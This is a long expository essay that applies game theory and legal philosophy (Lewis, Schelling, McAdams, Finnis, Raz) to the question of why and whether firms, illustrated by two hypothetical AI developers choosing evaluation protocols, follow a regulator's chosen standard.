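# Why firms follow a regulator's chosen standard: coordination, authority, penalties and merit

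## What it means for a chosen standard to bind

A standard is a shared rule for how to make, measure or do something, such as the gauge of a railway or the shape of an electrical plug. Often several candidates would work, but firms rank them differently because each has usually built its products around the one it prefers. When a regulator picks one, firms that wanted another sometimes adopt the regulator's choice anyway. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, say each firm follows because it expects the rest to follow. Legal philosophers also ask whether the firms ought to follow, including those that think the regulator picked badly.

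Take two AI developers, Alder and Birch, which must each report how their systems perform under test protocol A or test protocol B. Alder has built its testing around A and Birch has built its testing around B. Customers can compare the two sets of results only if both developers used the same protocol, so a mismatch is worth nothing to either of them. With invented numbers, and Alder's payoff first in each cell, the situation looks like this:

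| | Birch uses A | Birch uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alder uses A | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Alder uses B | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both developers using A is an equilibrium, because Alder already has its best result and Birch, though it would prefer that both use B, would drop from 3 to 0 if it switched alone. Both using B is an equilibrium for the same reason with the roles reversed, but the two mismatches are not equilibria.

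A coordination problem is a situation with more than one stable outcome, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, made the idea central to the philosophy of social rules and added the condition that the parties' interests must mostly coincide. His test compares the gap between the parties' payoffs within a cell to the gaps between cells. Here the largest gap within a cell is 2 and the largest between cells is 5, so Alder and Birch's shared interest in matching is much larger than their disagreement over which match is best. A coordination problem like theirs, in which everyone prefers matching but they disagree about which match is best, is called a "battle of the sexes", after an old story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but cannot agree where.

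Without help, the two developers can do badly. Besides the two matches, the game has an equilibrium in which each developer picks at random, with Alder choosing A five times in eight and Birch choosing A three times in eight. (With Alder at 5/8, Birch expects 3 × 5/8 from A and the same amount, 5 × 3/8, from B, so it has no reason to change its own odds. The same reasoning applies to Alder.) They then match in 30 cases out of 64, a little under half, and each expects a payoff of 15/8 (1.875). That is less than the 3 that Birch gets by giving in and using A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) works through a similar case with two diners and two restaurants, in which guessing also leaves both parties worse off than conceding would.

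The standard example of a coordination problem involves much less conflict than this one. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road and hardly care which. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets up the no-conflict game with a payoff of 1 for each of two players if their choices match and 0 if they don't. A government that picks the right-hand side disappoints nobody, whereas a regulator that picks A leaves Birch with 2 less than it would get from the match it wanted. So an explanation of why drivers keep to the right may not apply to firms. Lewis's definition of a convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, requires everyone to have approximately the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and Alder and Birch fit that requirement poorly.

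Suppose instead that the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each could quietly skip an expensive test. Each is better off skipping it whether or not its rival runs it, though both would be better off if both ran it than if both skipped it. Self-interested developers will therefore both skip the test, and assuring each that the other will run it doesn't change this. In a coordination game, by contrast, knowing that Alder will use protocol A gives Birch enough reason to use A too. It therefore matters a great deal which of the two games a proposed standard resembles.

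### Complying, having a reason and having a duty

Suppose the regulator picks A. The claim that its choice "binds" Birch could mean three different things, which people easily confuse.

Saying that standard A binds Birch could mean that Birch in fact reports under A. Evidence can settle this claim about behaviour, but counting the firms that use A isn't enough, because Alder would have used A anyway. The count has to be compared with what firms would have done if the regulator had picked B or said nothing. Complying also differs from obeying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) explains obeying as letting the directive itself guide one's action, and cites the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, for whom obeying someone means doing what he says because he says it. If Birch uses A only because it expects Alder to, Birch complies without obeying anyone.

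It could mean that Birch has a reason to report under A. A reason counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed. Lewis argued that a party to a coordination problem has a decisive reason to do its part once it is confident enough that the others will do theirs, and that the payoffs determine how much confidence is enough. If *p* is the probability that Alder uses A, Birch's expected payoff is 3*p* from A and 5(1 − *p*) from B, so A is the better choice once *p* passes 5/8, or 62.5%. Alder needs only 37.5% confidence in Birch to choose A. Birch, the disappointed firm, therefore needs more convincing that the other firm will use A, but it doesn't need to think any better of the protocol itself, provided the payoffs don't change.

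Or it could mean that Birch has a duty to report under A. A duty differs from a very strong reason, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal obligation show. People have an obligation to keep off a stranger's lawn, though the reason for doing so may be trivial. High courts have important reasons not to reverse themselves too often, but no legal obligation to refrain. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained the difference in terms of pre-emptive reasons, which replace one's own weighing of the merits instead of joining it. Birch would weigh an ordinary reason to follow the regulator along with its engineers' view that B was better, but a pre-emptive reason would require it to stop weighing the engineers' view at all. Some philosophers doubt that any reason works like this, and others prefer to speak of a presumption, which good enough grounds can rebut.

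If firms had a duty to follow the regulator, the regulator would normally have standing to demand that they comply. A consultant has no such standing, even when a firm is foolish to ignore the consultant's advice.

The duty in question is moral. If a statute requires protocol A, the statute alone gives Birch a legal duty to use it. Philosophers dispute whether legal duties, or a public body's choices generally, bind people morally. That dispute matters even for standards that no statute requires.

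Flanigan (2019), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, recommends asking whether people have reasons to obey the law before asking whether they have an obligation to. Flanigan holds that people do have moral reasons to obey the law because it is the law, and that these very plausibly often add up to an obligation. Even on that view, getting from reasons to an obligation takes an argument. Lewis argued that anyone who breaks an existing convention acts against his own preferences and those of the people who rely on him, and that other things being equal one ought not to do that. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could share a convention in Lewis's sense without ever regarding it as a norm or reproaching those who depart from it.

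Whichever sense of "bind" is meant, firms have to know what the regulator chose. On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A developer with only that announcement could not match its own tests to the framework or predict that its rivals would match theirs. Raz argued more generally about law that people benefit from an authority's decision only if they can find out what it is without reopening the argument it was meant to end.

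### Independent of the merits, up to a point

A regulator's choice would be of little use if it bound only the firms that already agreed with it. To bind the others, it must give them what the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a content-independent reason, which is a reason to do what someone directed because they directed it, whatever the directive says. Gur (2011), in *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?*, quotes Hart's account, in which a commander intends a command to work as a reason "independently of the nature or character of the actions to be done". In Raz's example, an authority can order someone to leave the room or to stay in it, and either order gives that person a reason to follow it.

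Gur grants that it seems odd for a bare say-so to create a reason to comply. On his account, the idea that a legal requirement supplies a reason merely by existing holds up only as a description of how people inside a legal system think. But a reason can be independent of a rule's content and still rest on something valuable about the rule-maker: its fair procedure, its better information, or its being prominent enough to get everybody doing the same thing, which is the coordination reason. A law requiring people to drive on the right gives them a compelling reason to do so, and if the law had said left, they would have had an equally compelling reason to drive on the left.

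Gur says in a footnote that the coordination reason is independent of what the legislature picks "within a certain range of possibilities". Raz's definition similarly counts the authority's word as a reason "within certain limits". The claim that Birch should follow the regulator's choice independently of its merits could mean that Birch should follow any standard at all, or only any standard within some range, and the coordination argument supports only the narrower claim.

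The acceptable range is the set of standards that every party would rather share than have no common standard. A and B are both in it, since matching on either gives both developers a payoff above the 0 they get from a mismatch. Suppose a third protocol, C, requires developers to publish details that Alder can easily give away but Birch can't, so that matching on C gives Alder 6 and Birch −1. C is outside the range, and if the regulator picks it, Birch does better by not adopting it, even when it is certain that Alder will comply. Both using C isn't an equilibrium, so expecting everyone else to follow gives Birch no reason to follow.

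Protocol D is clumsy and nobody likes it. Matching on D is worth 1 to each developer, and both would be better off matching on either A or B. D is still inside the range, because 1 is more than the 0 they get without a common standard, and each does best by using D if it expects the other to. So even the narrower claim covers standards that every firm thinks inferior. Which standards it covers depends on what firms can get without a common one. If each developer could get 2 by reporting under whatever protocol it liked, D would drop out of the range and A and B would stay in.

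The range reflects only the payoffs of the parties who have to coordinate. A protocol that fails to detect dangerous behaviour could suit Alder and Birch very well and fall comfortably within the range. That failure doesn't affect a prediction about whether they will use the protocol, but it matters a great deal to whether they have a duty to, because the public has an interest in the result and the table doesn't include the public's payoffs.

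### Evaluation standards and safety standards

Protocols A and B are evaluation standards, which are common rules for testing and scoring an AI system. A safety standard is a common rule for what a developer must do or when it must do it. Car regulation has both. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) describes how the American road-safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies and publishes the data, and also sets national vehicle standards. By contrast, the government has largely trusted the AI industry to police itself.

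Evaluation standards for AI have begun to appear. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union has completed its first guidance on good practice in testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with a US government centre to measure how far a model helps with work that could serve good or bad ends. A score on DualChem doesn't by itself oblige a developer to do anything, but a rule requiring extra safeguards before anyone releases a model that scores above some threshold on DualChem would be a safety standard that incorporates an evaluation standard.

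Safety standards tend to call for burdensome steps. For example, the voluntary federal practices described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* include shutting down undesired behaviour by AI agents and confirming that it is contained before the agents resume work.

How much a developer gives up by complying affects which game the firms are playing. A developer that wants customers to trust its results will run some test anyway, and once everyone has settled on A, running A need not cost much more than running B. Birch's loss is mostly the difference between the two protocols. A developer that halts a training run loses time whether or not its rivals halt theirs. If they all halt, it no longer falls behind them, but its machines still sit idle and its product still comes out later. Each developer may therefore be tempted to keep training while the others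 halt, which is again a prisoner's dilemma.

This is only a tendency, with exceptions in both directions. An evaluation standard can be expensive, or can expose a weakness that a firm would rather hide. And a safety step may repay its cost if every firm takes it, for instance if one firm's accident would damage the whole industry. The firms are then in a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all stay with the stag and badly if they go off separately after rabbits. Each hunter does best to stay as long as he trusts the others to stay, so a regulator's announcement can help by building that trust. Whether a given safety rule is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on the actual costs and benefits, so calling it "coordination" doesn't show which it is.

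### Four views

Two of the main views about chosen standards concern why firms comply, and the other two concern whether they ought to. The expectations view holds that firms comply out of self-interest once a public choice has made one standard a focal point, the outcome that parties expect one another to choose because it stands out. The penalties-and-merit view holds that firms comply because of fines, legal advantages or the standard's quality, and that coordination explains rather little.

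The authority view holds that a regulator that settles coordination problems well can create a duty to follow its choice. It draws on the legal philosopher John Finnis, who held that communities need authority to settle such problems without waiting for everyone to agree. The reason-without-duty view, which draws on Leslie Green and David Enoch, holds that the regulator's choice changes the facts to which a firm's existing reasons apply. On this view, Birch may now have an excellent reason to use A but owe the regulator no duty to do so.

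## The view that a public choice binds by changing expectations

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had arranged nothing in advance. Random guesses would almost never have matched, yet over half chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained that people in this position look for a focal point, a choice that each expects the other to think of. Grand Central was that place for his respondents, who lived in New Haven, though it was no better for meeting than the Empire State Building.

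A focal point can also favour some people over others. Schelling argued that people who need a signal to coordinate can't be choosy about where it comes from. He imagined a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. Nobody appointed him and he can't punish anyone, but even the drivers he holds back comply, because they get through sooner than they would if everyone kept edging forward. Similarly, whoever paints the white line down a road can put it well off centre, and the drivers on the narrower side will still gain nothing by ignoring it.

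McAdams (2000) argued in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* that laws work partly in the same way. Economists who studied law had concentrated on problems like the prisoner's dilemma, in which the state has to change the payoffs, usually by threatening a penalty. In a coordination problem, the state needs to change only what people expect of one another. McAdams claimed that economists had neglected this effect, not that it matters more than penalties do.

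### From an announcement to compliance

Suppose the regulator publishes a notice recommending protocol A, with no penalty attached. Alder and Birch both read it, and each knows that the other has read it. Birch now thinks Alder is more likely to use A, because Alder has seen the same recommendation and is also trying to predict what Birch will do. Each developer uses A once its estimate of the probability that the other will use A passes its threshold (5/8 for Birch, 3/8 for Alder), whether or not it respects the regulator.

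People seem to reason about one another like this. McAdams cites an experiment in which researchers asked people to name a flower. When the answer made no difference to their pay, 35.2% named the rose. Among people who earned more if they matched an anonymous partner, 66.7% named it. Many who had thought of another flower evidently expected most people to think of a rose.

How far an announcement has to move firms' estimates depends on what they expected beforehand. In the equilibrium in which each developer picks at random, both are exactly at their thresholds, so an announcement that raises their estimates even slightly makes both choose A. They then match every time instead of a little under half the time. Birch's payoff rises from 1.875 to 3 even though it didn't want A, just as drivers gain from a bystander who holds them back. But if both already use B, Birch is nearly certain that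 Alder will go on using it, and the same slight change in Birch's estimate doesn't affect its choice.

The threshold also rises with Birch's dislike of A. It equals the value to Birch of matching on B divided by the combined value of the two matches, here 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5%. If matching on A were worth only 1 to Birch, it would need to be 5/6 (83%) sure that Alder will use A. If Birch would still earn 1 by reporting under B alone, because some customers don't compare developers, the original threshold rises to 5/7 (about 71%). In an industry with many firms, the threshold can become a share of firms. If the payoff from a protocol grows in proportion to the number of others using it, Birch has to expect five in eight of the other firms to use A.

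It matters that the announcement is public because a public notice creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. If the regulator had written privately to each developer, both would know that it preferred A, but Birch couldn't tell whether Alder had heard. Even if Birch guessed that Alder had, it couldn't tell whether Alder knew that Birch had. Nobody can think through an endless series of beliefs, so McAdams thinks it is enough for the parties to hold the first one or two and have some reason to hold the rest, much as anyone who can multiply has reason to believe that 48 times 24 is 1,152 before working it out.

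When firms have only two protocols to choose from, a regulator that names A also makes B stand out as the one it didn't name. McAdams accepts that it isn't clear why logic should favour the option that someone mentions. He imagines two people in separate rooms who must pick the same colour, red or blue, just after both have watched a spinning arrow stop on blue. Most people's intuition is to pick blue, and he treats that intuition as strong evidence of what most people would do. Firms also seem likely to choose the protocol a regulator recommends, but because of psychology or habit rather than the payoffs.

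### Recommendations by coin toss

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in the 1970s that players can gain by tying their choices to an outside signal. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin in public and recommends A on heads and B on tails. On heads, if Alder uses A, Birch earns 3 by using A and 0 by using B, so it follows the recommendation. On tails, Alder is in the same position and follows too. The developers always match, and before the toss each can expect 4, the average of 5 and 3. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each party receives a recommendation based on an outside signal and does best by following it if the others follow theirs. Developers who each tossed their own coin could not both do as well, because their choices would sometimes differ.

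A signal is worth more when the parties disagree more. McAdams reports a calculation by Jennifer Brown and Ian Ayres for a game in which each player gets 5 from matching on their preferred option and 1 from matching on the other, instead of 5 and 3. Without a mediator, the players match only 28% of the time and expect 0.83 each, whereas each can expect 3 if they both follow a mediator's coin toss. But the greater disagreement also makes the signal harder to follow, because the player who loses the toss has to be at least 83% sure that the other will follow it.

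A coin toss contains no information about test protocols, so correlated equilibrium shows how firms could sensibly follow a recommendation whatever its merits, but not that they will. If Alder ignores the coin and always uses A, Birch should ignore it as well. The economist Roger Myerson observed that neither player can expect to gain by disobeying a mediator if that player expects the other to obey. McAdams attributes this expectation to the mediator's recommendation making one solution focal. Only observation can settle whether people think this way. He wrote in 2000 that the experiments then available supported his claim only indirectly, because they didn't concern law.

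### When an announcement has this effect

The theory applies only where more than one outcome is stable. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* describes a lecture in which McAdams discussed a smoker and a non-smoker who both regard an altercation as the worst outcome. Each will give way if he expects the other to insist, so a smoking ban can settle which of them gives way. But some people are happy to get into a shouting match and will insist whatever the other does. McAdams said that influencing them takes penalties or a belief in the law's legitimacy. Any firm in a prisoner's dilemma is in a similar position, and so is Birch with protocol C, which would leave Birch worse off than having no common standard.

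Firms must also learn what the regulator chose and know that their rivals have learned it. McAdams admits that the public often does not know what a law says. A regulator dealing with a handful of AI developers has an easier task than a legislature trying to reach every driver, but it still has to publish the standard.

The rule also has to be clear. In one of McAdams's examples, everyone would save time if cars on smaller roads yielded to cars on larger ones. But many roads are nearly the same size, and drivers who misjudge them collide, so people may settle on yielding to the right, which is slower but easy to apply. The better rule becomes usable if the state puts green poles on one road wherever the two differ significantly in size. A test protocol can be similarly unclear. If protocol A didn't fix how many attempts a system gets at each question, Alder and Birch could both report honestly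 under A, and customers still couldn't compare the results.

An announcement may also fail if a firm that followed it alone would lose a great deal. McAdams gives the example of air traffic, where pilots might not trust one another to follow a voluntary rule because one failure means a crash. They might take expensive precautions instead, or not fly. Suppose Birch would lose 5 if it were the only firm to use A, perhaps because it had rebuilt its testing for nothing. It would then have to be 10/13 (77%) sure that Alder would use A before it switched.

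An announcement competes with other focal points, above all with what people already do. McAdams concedes that if everyone drives on the right, an unenforced proclamation to drive on the left would probably change nothing. But he argues that an existing practice persists only because past behaviour is itself focal. People keep to the right because they expect others to keep doing so, and anything that makes them doubt that expectation could upset the practice.

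McAdams illustrates the point with an invented airport lounge that has 100 seats and 50 passengers, 10 of whom smoke as they please. The state marks the 25 worst seats as non-smoking and threatens nobody. Non-smokers go there to be near one another and smokers take the better seats, so hardly anyone smokes in the marked area. Because the rule seems to be working, non-smokers start to expect that a smoker who enters the area will give way, and they become more willing to object. The state can then extend the area until it covers the whole lounge. A regulator might similarly start with tests for a new kind of AI system, for which no firm has an established protocol. The lounge is only a thought experiment, though, and firms with an installed base, meaning equipment and practices already tied to the old standard, have a further reason not to switch.

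### Regulators, trade associations and market leaders

Schelling's bystander had no official position, and a trade association or a dominant firm can also announce a standard, but McAdams thinks the state often has an advantage. The press covers new laws, governments put them on signs, and the risk of a penalty gives people a reason to find out what the law requires. Suppose that many organisations have endorsed each of three measuring systems and nobody knows the exact count. One more endorsement makes no difference unless it comes from a source that everyone regards as different in kind, such as a state whose officials all endorse the same system. As people notice that behaviour tends to follow what lawmakers announce, they pay more attention to the next announcement, even though the lawmakers caused the behaviour they seemed to predict.

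This advantage disappears when governments disagree. McAdams notes that if several local governments backed different systems and only one religious leader took a side, people might coordinate on the leader's choice. By the same reasoning, if several national regulators each picked a different protocol, firms might follow an international trade association's choice instead.

A market leader can adopt a standard as well as announce it. If Alder visibly and irreversibly builds its business on A, Birch does best by following, and the firms don't need a regulator. But Birch can try the same thing with B, and each firm will claim to be committed whether or not it is, so McAdams doubts that talking would always settle a battle of the sexes game. A regulator with no protocol of its own to sell avoids this problem, unless the firms suspect it of favouring one of them.

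The regulator's choice can matter even if the firms negotiate afterwards. Once both expect to end up using A if the talks fail, Alder can refuse to discuss B, and Birch's threat to hold out becomes hard to believe.

### When the enforcers also have to coordinate

The notice has so far carried no penalty, but the economist Kaushik Basu argues in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) that expectations also explain laws that do. He objects to economists' usual treatment of a fine as a change in payoffs, because a new statute is only ink on paper and the inspector who is to impose the fine also has choices and incentives. If inspectors, judges and ministers all behaved as before, the statute would change nothing. They behave differently because each expects the others to. On his account, a law can only move people to an outcome that was already an equilibrium of the game that includes officials as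 players.

If Basu is right, penalties and expectations aren't fundamentally rival explanations. But Birch might use A because it expects Alder to use A, or because it expects an inspector to fine it for using B. Evidence can separate these two expectations, and the dispute between the expectations view and the penalties-and-merit view is about which has more influence.

Private parties can be the enforcers too. In *What Is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model a seller who may cheat two buyers. A boycott by one buyer isn't enough to deter the seller, and the buyers have different ideas of what counts as cheating, so neither knows when the other will boycott. A public body that classifies conduct as wrongful lets them boycott together. Hadfield and Weingast argue that it can do this only if its rules are public, clear and stable, and close enough to each buyer's own view that both are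 willing to take part. With the two protocols, the enforcers would be customers, each of whom rejects results reported under B because it expects the others to do the same.

McAdams's historical example is medieval Iceland, where for several hundred years the courts gave judgments but had no police or sheriffs to carry them out. The winner's relatives enforced them instead. McAdams suggests that a ruling led everyone to expect the winning side to fight for its claim and the losing side to back down, so that often nobody had to fight. He allows that the full explanation must be more complex. The relatives were prepared to use force, and Icelanders may have respected their courts. The case therefore shows that a legal order can work without official enforcement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expectations.

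### How much the theory explains

The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, recalls that research on law and social norms lost momentum after the 1990s, partly because its game-theoretic models seemed to "explain too much". They could show that orderly behaviour was consistent with rationality, but were worse at showing that rationality required it. Posner's criticism is of that whole literature, and he praises McAdams's 2015 book for its care about the limits of focal points. The worry still applies to Alder and Birch. If Birch adopts A, one can say that the regulator's notice was focal, and if it stays with B, one can say that past practice was more focal. Unless someone decides beforehand which should be more focal, neither result counts against the theory.

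McAdams had offered a partial answer in 2000, when he called the strength of a focal point an empirical question and outlined a test. Pairs of players would first play a game that always favours one side. The experimenters would then change the payoffs so that either side could come out ahead. They would tell one group nothing, or only that random events had changed the payoffs, and tell another group that the change was a chance for the losing side to insist. The theory predicts that the losing side will prevail more often in the second group, and any other result would count against it. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, which reports laboratory tests of the theory, describes the focal effect as exceedingly difficult to test in the field. Researchers would want to know what firms expected of their rivals before and after an announcement, and firms rarely publish that.

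Gulati, in *Compliance on the Cheap*, finds McAdams's reasoning persuasive but wonders how often law works this way in practice. In his home town in India, he writes, drivers treat stop signs as suggestions, and anyone who came to a full stop would probably cause an accident because nobody else would expect it. The theory explains why this pattern lasts, but not why drivers expect others to stop at the same sign in some countries and not in others. Gulati suggests that drivers may distrust the state's judgement, doubt that anyone else will comply, or know that the police are corrupt. If the reason is distrust or corruption, a sign that works still does so by changing expectations, but whether it changes them depends on legitimacy or penalties. He also warns that a government can misjudge which standard is best and entrench a poor one by endorsing it.

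Robert Ellickson raises another objection in *Forceful Self-Help and Private Voice* (2018), arguing that McAdams exaggerates the importance of law compared with other means of social control. McAdams had already granted part of this in 2000, when he wrote that private people and institutions create focal points too, and that anyone who owned a road could paint the line. He aimed to show that law has this effect, not that the state always produces it best. The theory can accommodate this point, but it limits the credit a regulator can take. If a trade association was about to bring everyone round to A anyway, the regulator's notice made very little difference.

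Wax (2000), in *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, accepts the basic mechanism but doubts it can do much about conventions that keep one group down. In most of McAdams's examples people can swap roles, so a driver who yields today may go first tomorrow. Wax considers conflicts in which people are stuck in their roles, often because of sex or race, and one side has more to gain from insisting and less to fear from a fight. People already coordinate around the visible trait, so they don't need the law to give them a focal point. Those who would benefit most from a change also run the greatest risk by pressing for it. She thinks such conventions change mainly because people on the losing side, morally outraged and encouraged by the law, insist even though it hurts them.

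Birch is more like the people in Wax's examples than like a driver at a crossroads, because it has built its testing around B and can't trade places with Alder next time. Firms are less likely than outraged people to sacrifice their own interests for a better convention.

After Wax's comment, McAdams added an example with fixed roles and unequal payoffs, though he didn't present it as a reply. A landlord wants to enter a rented home at any hour, and the tenant wants privacy. At first the tenant loses 5 in a fight and the landlord only 1, while either loses 2 by giving way to the other's demand. The landlord therefore insists whatever the tenant does, and an announcement can't change that. The state then makes landlords liable for unreasonable entry, but suing is slow and risky, so each side now loses 3 in a fight. Each would now rather give way than fight if the other insists. The weak penalty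 has thus created a second stable outcome, in which the landlord gives way, but hasn't settled the dispute. McAdams argues that the law's focal effect can then tip the parties into this new outcome.

The same thing could happen with protocol C, which gives Alder 6 and Birch −1 if both adopt it. Suppose the regulator imposes a fine worth 2 on any developer that doesn't use C, and a mismatch is still worth nothing before any fine. If Alder uses C, Birch now loses 1 by joining it and 2 by refusing, so it joins. But both developers could also stay on A and pay the fine, leaving Alder with 3 and Birch with 1. Neither would then gain by moving to C alone, so whether the fine works depends on what each expects the other to do. If the fine were above 3, both using C would be the only equilibrium.

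## The view that coordinating well gives a regulator authority

Suppose the regulator recommends A, Alder adopts it, and Birch goes on reporting under B. Judged by its own payoffs, Birch has made a mistake, because it gets 0 when it could have had 3. The authority view holds that Birch may also have done wrong. The argument for it starts like this:

1. Achieving some worthwhile end requires many people to follow a common scheme.
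2. Several different schemes would serve that end.
3. The people concerned won't all agree on one of them.
4. Some body can settle the choice, because people will generally follow the scheme it picks.
5. So that body's choice gives those subject to it a reason they lacked before, which is a reason to follow that scheme in particular.

The two developers' goal might be test results that customers and the public can compare, and Birch's new reason is a reason to use A.

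Premise 4 is a factual claim, and focal points are one explanation of how it could be true. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis gave this fact a great deal of moral weight. He held that if people will by and large do what someone says and ignore rival instructions, that is normally enough to give that person authority, unless constitutional rules assign it to somebody else. On his view, rulers don't need the consent of the governed.

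The conclusion mentions only a reason, which is less than a duty. Finnis tries to establish the duty by appealing to fairness among people who live under the same laws. Raz appeals to the service an authority performs for its subjects.

### Deciding what reason leaves open

The argument is much older than game theory. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas distinguished two ways of deriving human laws from moral principles. A lawmaker can deduce the ban on killing from the principle that one should harm nobody. But the principle that wrongdoers deserve punishment doesn't determine the right penalty for theft, so someone has to choose one. Aquinas called this *determinatio* and compared it to a builder deciding on the shape of a house he has to build. Rules made this way have only the force of human law, whereas killing would be wrong even without a statute.

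In *Philosophy of Law*, Finnis (2011) applies the idea to countless arrangements that a just and prosperous community needs. Each could reasonably take several forms, so putting one in place requires a decision between "incompatible acceptable alternatives". The decision brings its benefits only if nearly everyone keeps to it, including those who still think another option was better. In his 1980 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that authority is needed "precisely, to substitute for unanimity" in settling such matters.

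Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, went further and claimed that a group can coordinate only through unanimity or authority. Even people who all agree on a plan will need authority if any of them stop agreeing before they have carried it out.

Finnis gives the example of a river that a community could manage in four ways. It could keep the river pure, let everyone dump waste in it for free, allow unlimited dumping for a fee and spend the money on other drinking water and health services, or limit dumping and enforce the limit so that some fish and plants survive. Finnis supposes that a quarter of the population favours each scheme. If people simply act on their own preferences, each scheme gets 25% compliance, which is too little for any of them to do much good. Even people with entirely good intentions could disagree about the river,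 because each scheme has benefits that the others lack. They therefore need to agree on whose choice will settle the matter.

### Finnis's wider sense of coordination

This sounds like the game Alder and Birch are playing, but Finnis denies that the game theorists' coordination problem can explain law. If two people want to meet and a signal has made one meeting place stand out, neither has any motive to go elsewhere. Someone who did so would be irrational, which is different from doing wrong. But laws have to deal with people who would gain by breaking them. Many people along the river would also rather have no scheme than any of the likely ones, so they aren't in the game theorists' kind of coordination problem.

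Finnis therefore uses the term more widely. For him, people have a coordination problem when acting together would bring many of them significant benefits they couldn't otherwise get, they share enough of an interest to make some joint scheme attractive, and they must select a scheme in a way that gets people to follow it. Not everyone has to prefer each possible scheme to having none. He says Leslie Green's criticism of him in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983) was beside the point because it overlooked the difference between the wider and narrower senses, though he admits he should have made that difference more explicit.

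Finnis also objects to the payoffs. A game theorist's table requires each player to rank the outcomes consistently on a single scale. But one scheme for the river might be best for clean water, another for low administrative costs, and another for honest enforcement, and Finnis thinks there is no neutral scale for weighing these goods against each other. Giving Birch payoffs of 3 and 5 similarly assumes that someone at Birch has already weighed the accuracy of each test against its cost.

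The wider definition lets Finnis's argument apply to many safety standards. He points out that in a prisoner's dilemma, self-interested players have reason to support an enforceable rule and then break it in secret, while players who value fairness for its own sake can support the rule and also keep it. But this means the wider argument can't always rely on self-interest. In the game that Alder and Birch are playing, Birch does best by staying on A once Alder is there. A developer that could gain by quietly skipping an expensive test has no such incentive to comply, so the case for compliance rests on fairness.

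### The farmer and the river

Finnis took the river example from Raz, who had used it in 1979 to argue that there is no general duty to obey the law. Raz agreed that people have a moral reason to help keep rivers clean if enough others are doing so, and that a law can start such a practice. But he thought the reason came entirely from the practice, and would be the same if enthusiasts had persuaded everyone to adopt it or if it had developed on its own.

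Finnis replied with the example of a farmer who thinks the policy of clean rivers is bad for the country and for him. Neither a publicity campaign nor his neighbours' good example gives him enough reason to join in, but a statute does, because other people's obedience to the law protects his buildings, makes his customers pay and funds farm price supports. He also considers voting a fair way to settle national questions, and he expects the losers to comply when his side wins. So he ought to accept this burden too. Finnis called the law a "seamless web", meaning that its subjects may not pick and choose among its requirements.

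Finnis and Raz taught a seminar together at Oxford for decades, and Finnis's memoir *Joseph Raz* (2025) quotes Raz's remark that students came hoping for fierce clashes and mostly didn't get them. They were blunter in print. In *The Obligation to Obey*, Raz (1985) accused Finnis of arguing in a circle by assuming what he had to prove. Everyone agrees that legal systems don't let people choose which laws to obey, but Finnis had to show that people are morally bound to accept this. Raz added that lawmakers, like farmers, make mistakes, so a general duty to obey might save the river but also commit people to a bad law on the treatment of pensioners. He also doubted that fairness could support such a duty, since people often can't refuse the benefits of law and many breaches of the law harm nobody.

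Raz's most telling objection concerns the scheme for the river ten years later. If people have come to follow it by then, they have a reason to comply, but if they have forgotten it, complying usually achieves nothing. Since the law is the same in both cases, he concludes that the reason comes from the practice.

Finnis points to needs that outlast the original decision. People who have borne a rule's burden for others' benefit have a claim that those others should bear it in turn, and nobody can sensibly invest for the long term if past decisions are always open to question. The duty he describes is also more modest than Raz's criticism might suggest, because it is presumptive, and the injustice of a law or a person's other responsibilities can defeat it. In "Law as Co-ordination" (1989) he added that the law helps people coordinate for the common good without enlisting them in a single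 national project.

Raz seems right about a self-sustaining protocol. If every developer has reported under A for ten years, Birch would use A even if the regulator had closed. But test questions leak, and new kinds of system need new tests. If the regulator has to replace the protocol every year, Birch can't tell from last year's practice which new one to use. Firms then have a practice of following the regulator, which makes Finnis's claim that they must go on treating its choices as settled much more plausible.

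### Authority as a service

According to Cyr's *Functional and Existential Authorities* (2015), debate about the legitimacy of political authority now tends to centre on Raz's "service conception". In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. He answers with the service conception, under which an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have good reason to do.

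Under Raz's normal justification thesis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person has authority over another if the other is likely to act better on the reasons that apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The authority must base its directives on those same reasons, and the subject must treat the directives as pre-emptive. The reasons don't have to be selfish. If it is immoral to invest in countries that tolerate slavery, an investment consultant deserves deference only if her recommendations avoid those countries, however profitable investing there would be.

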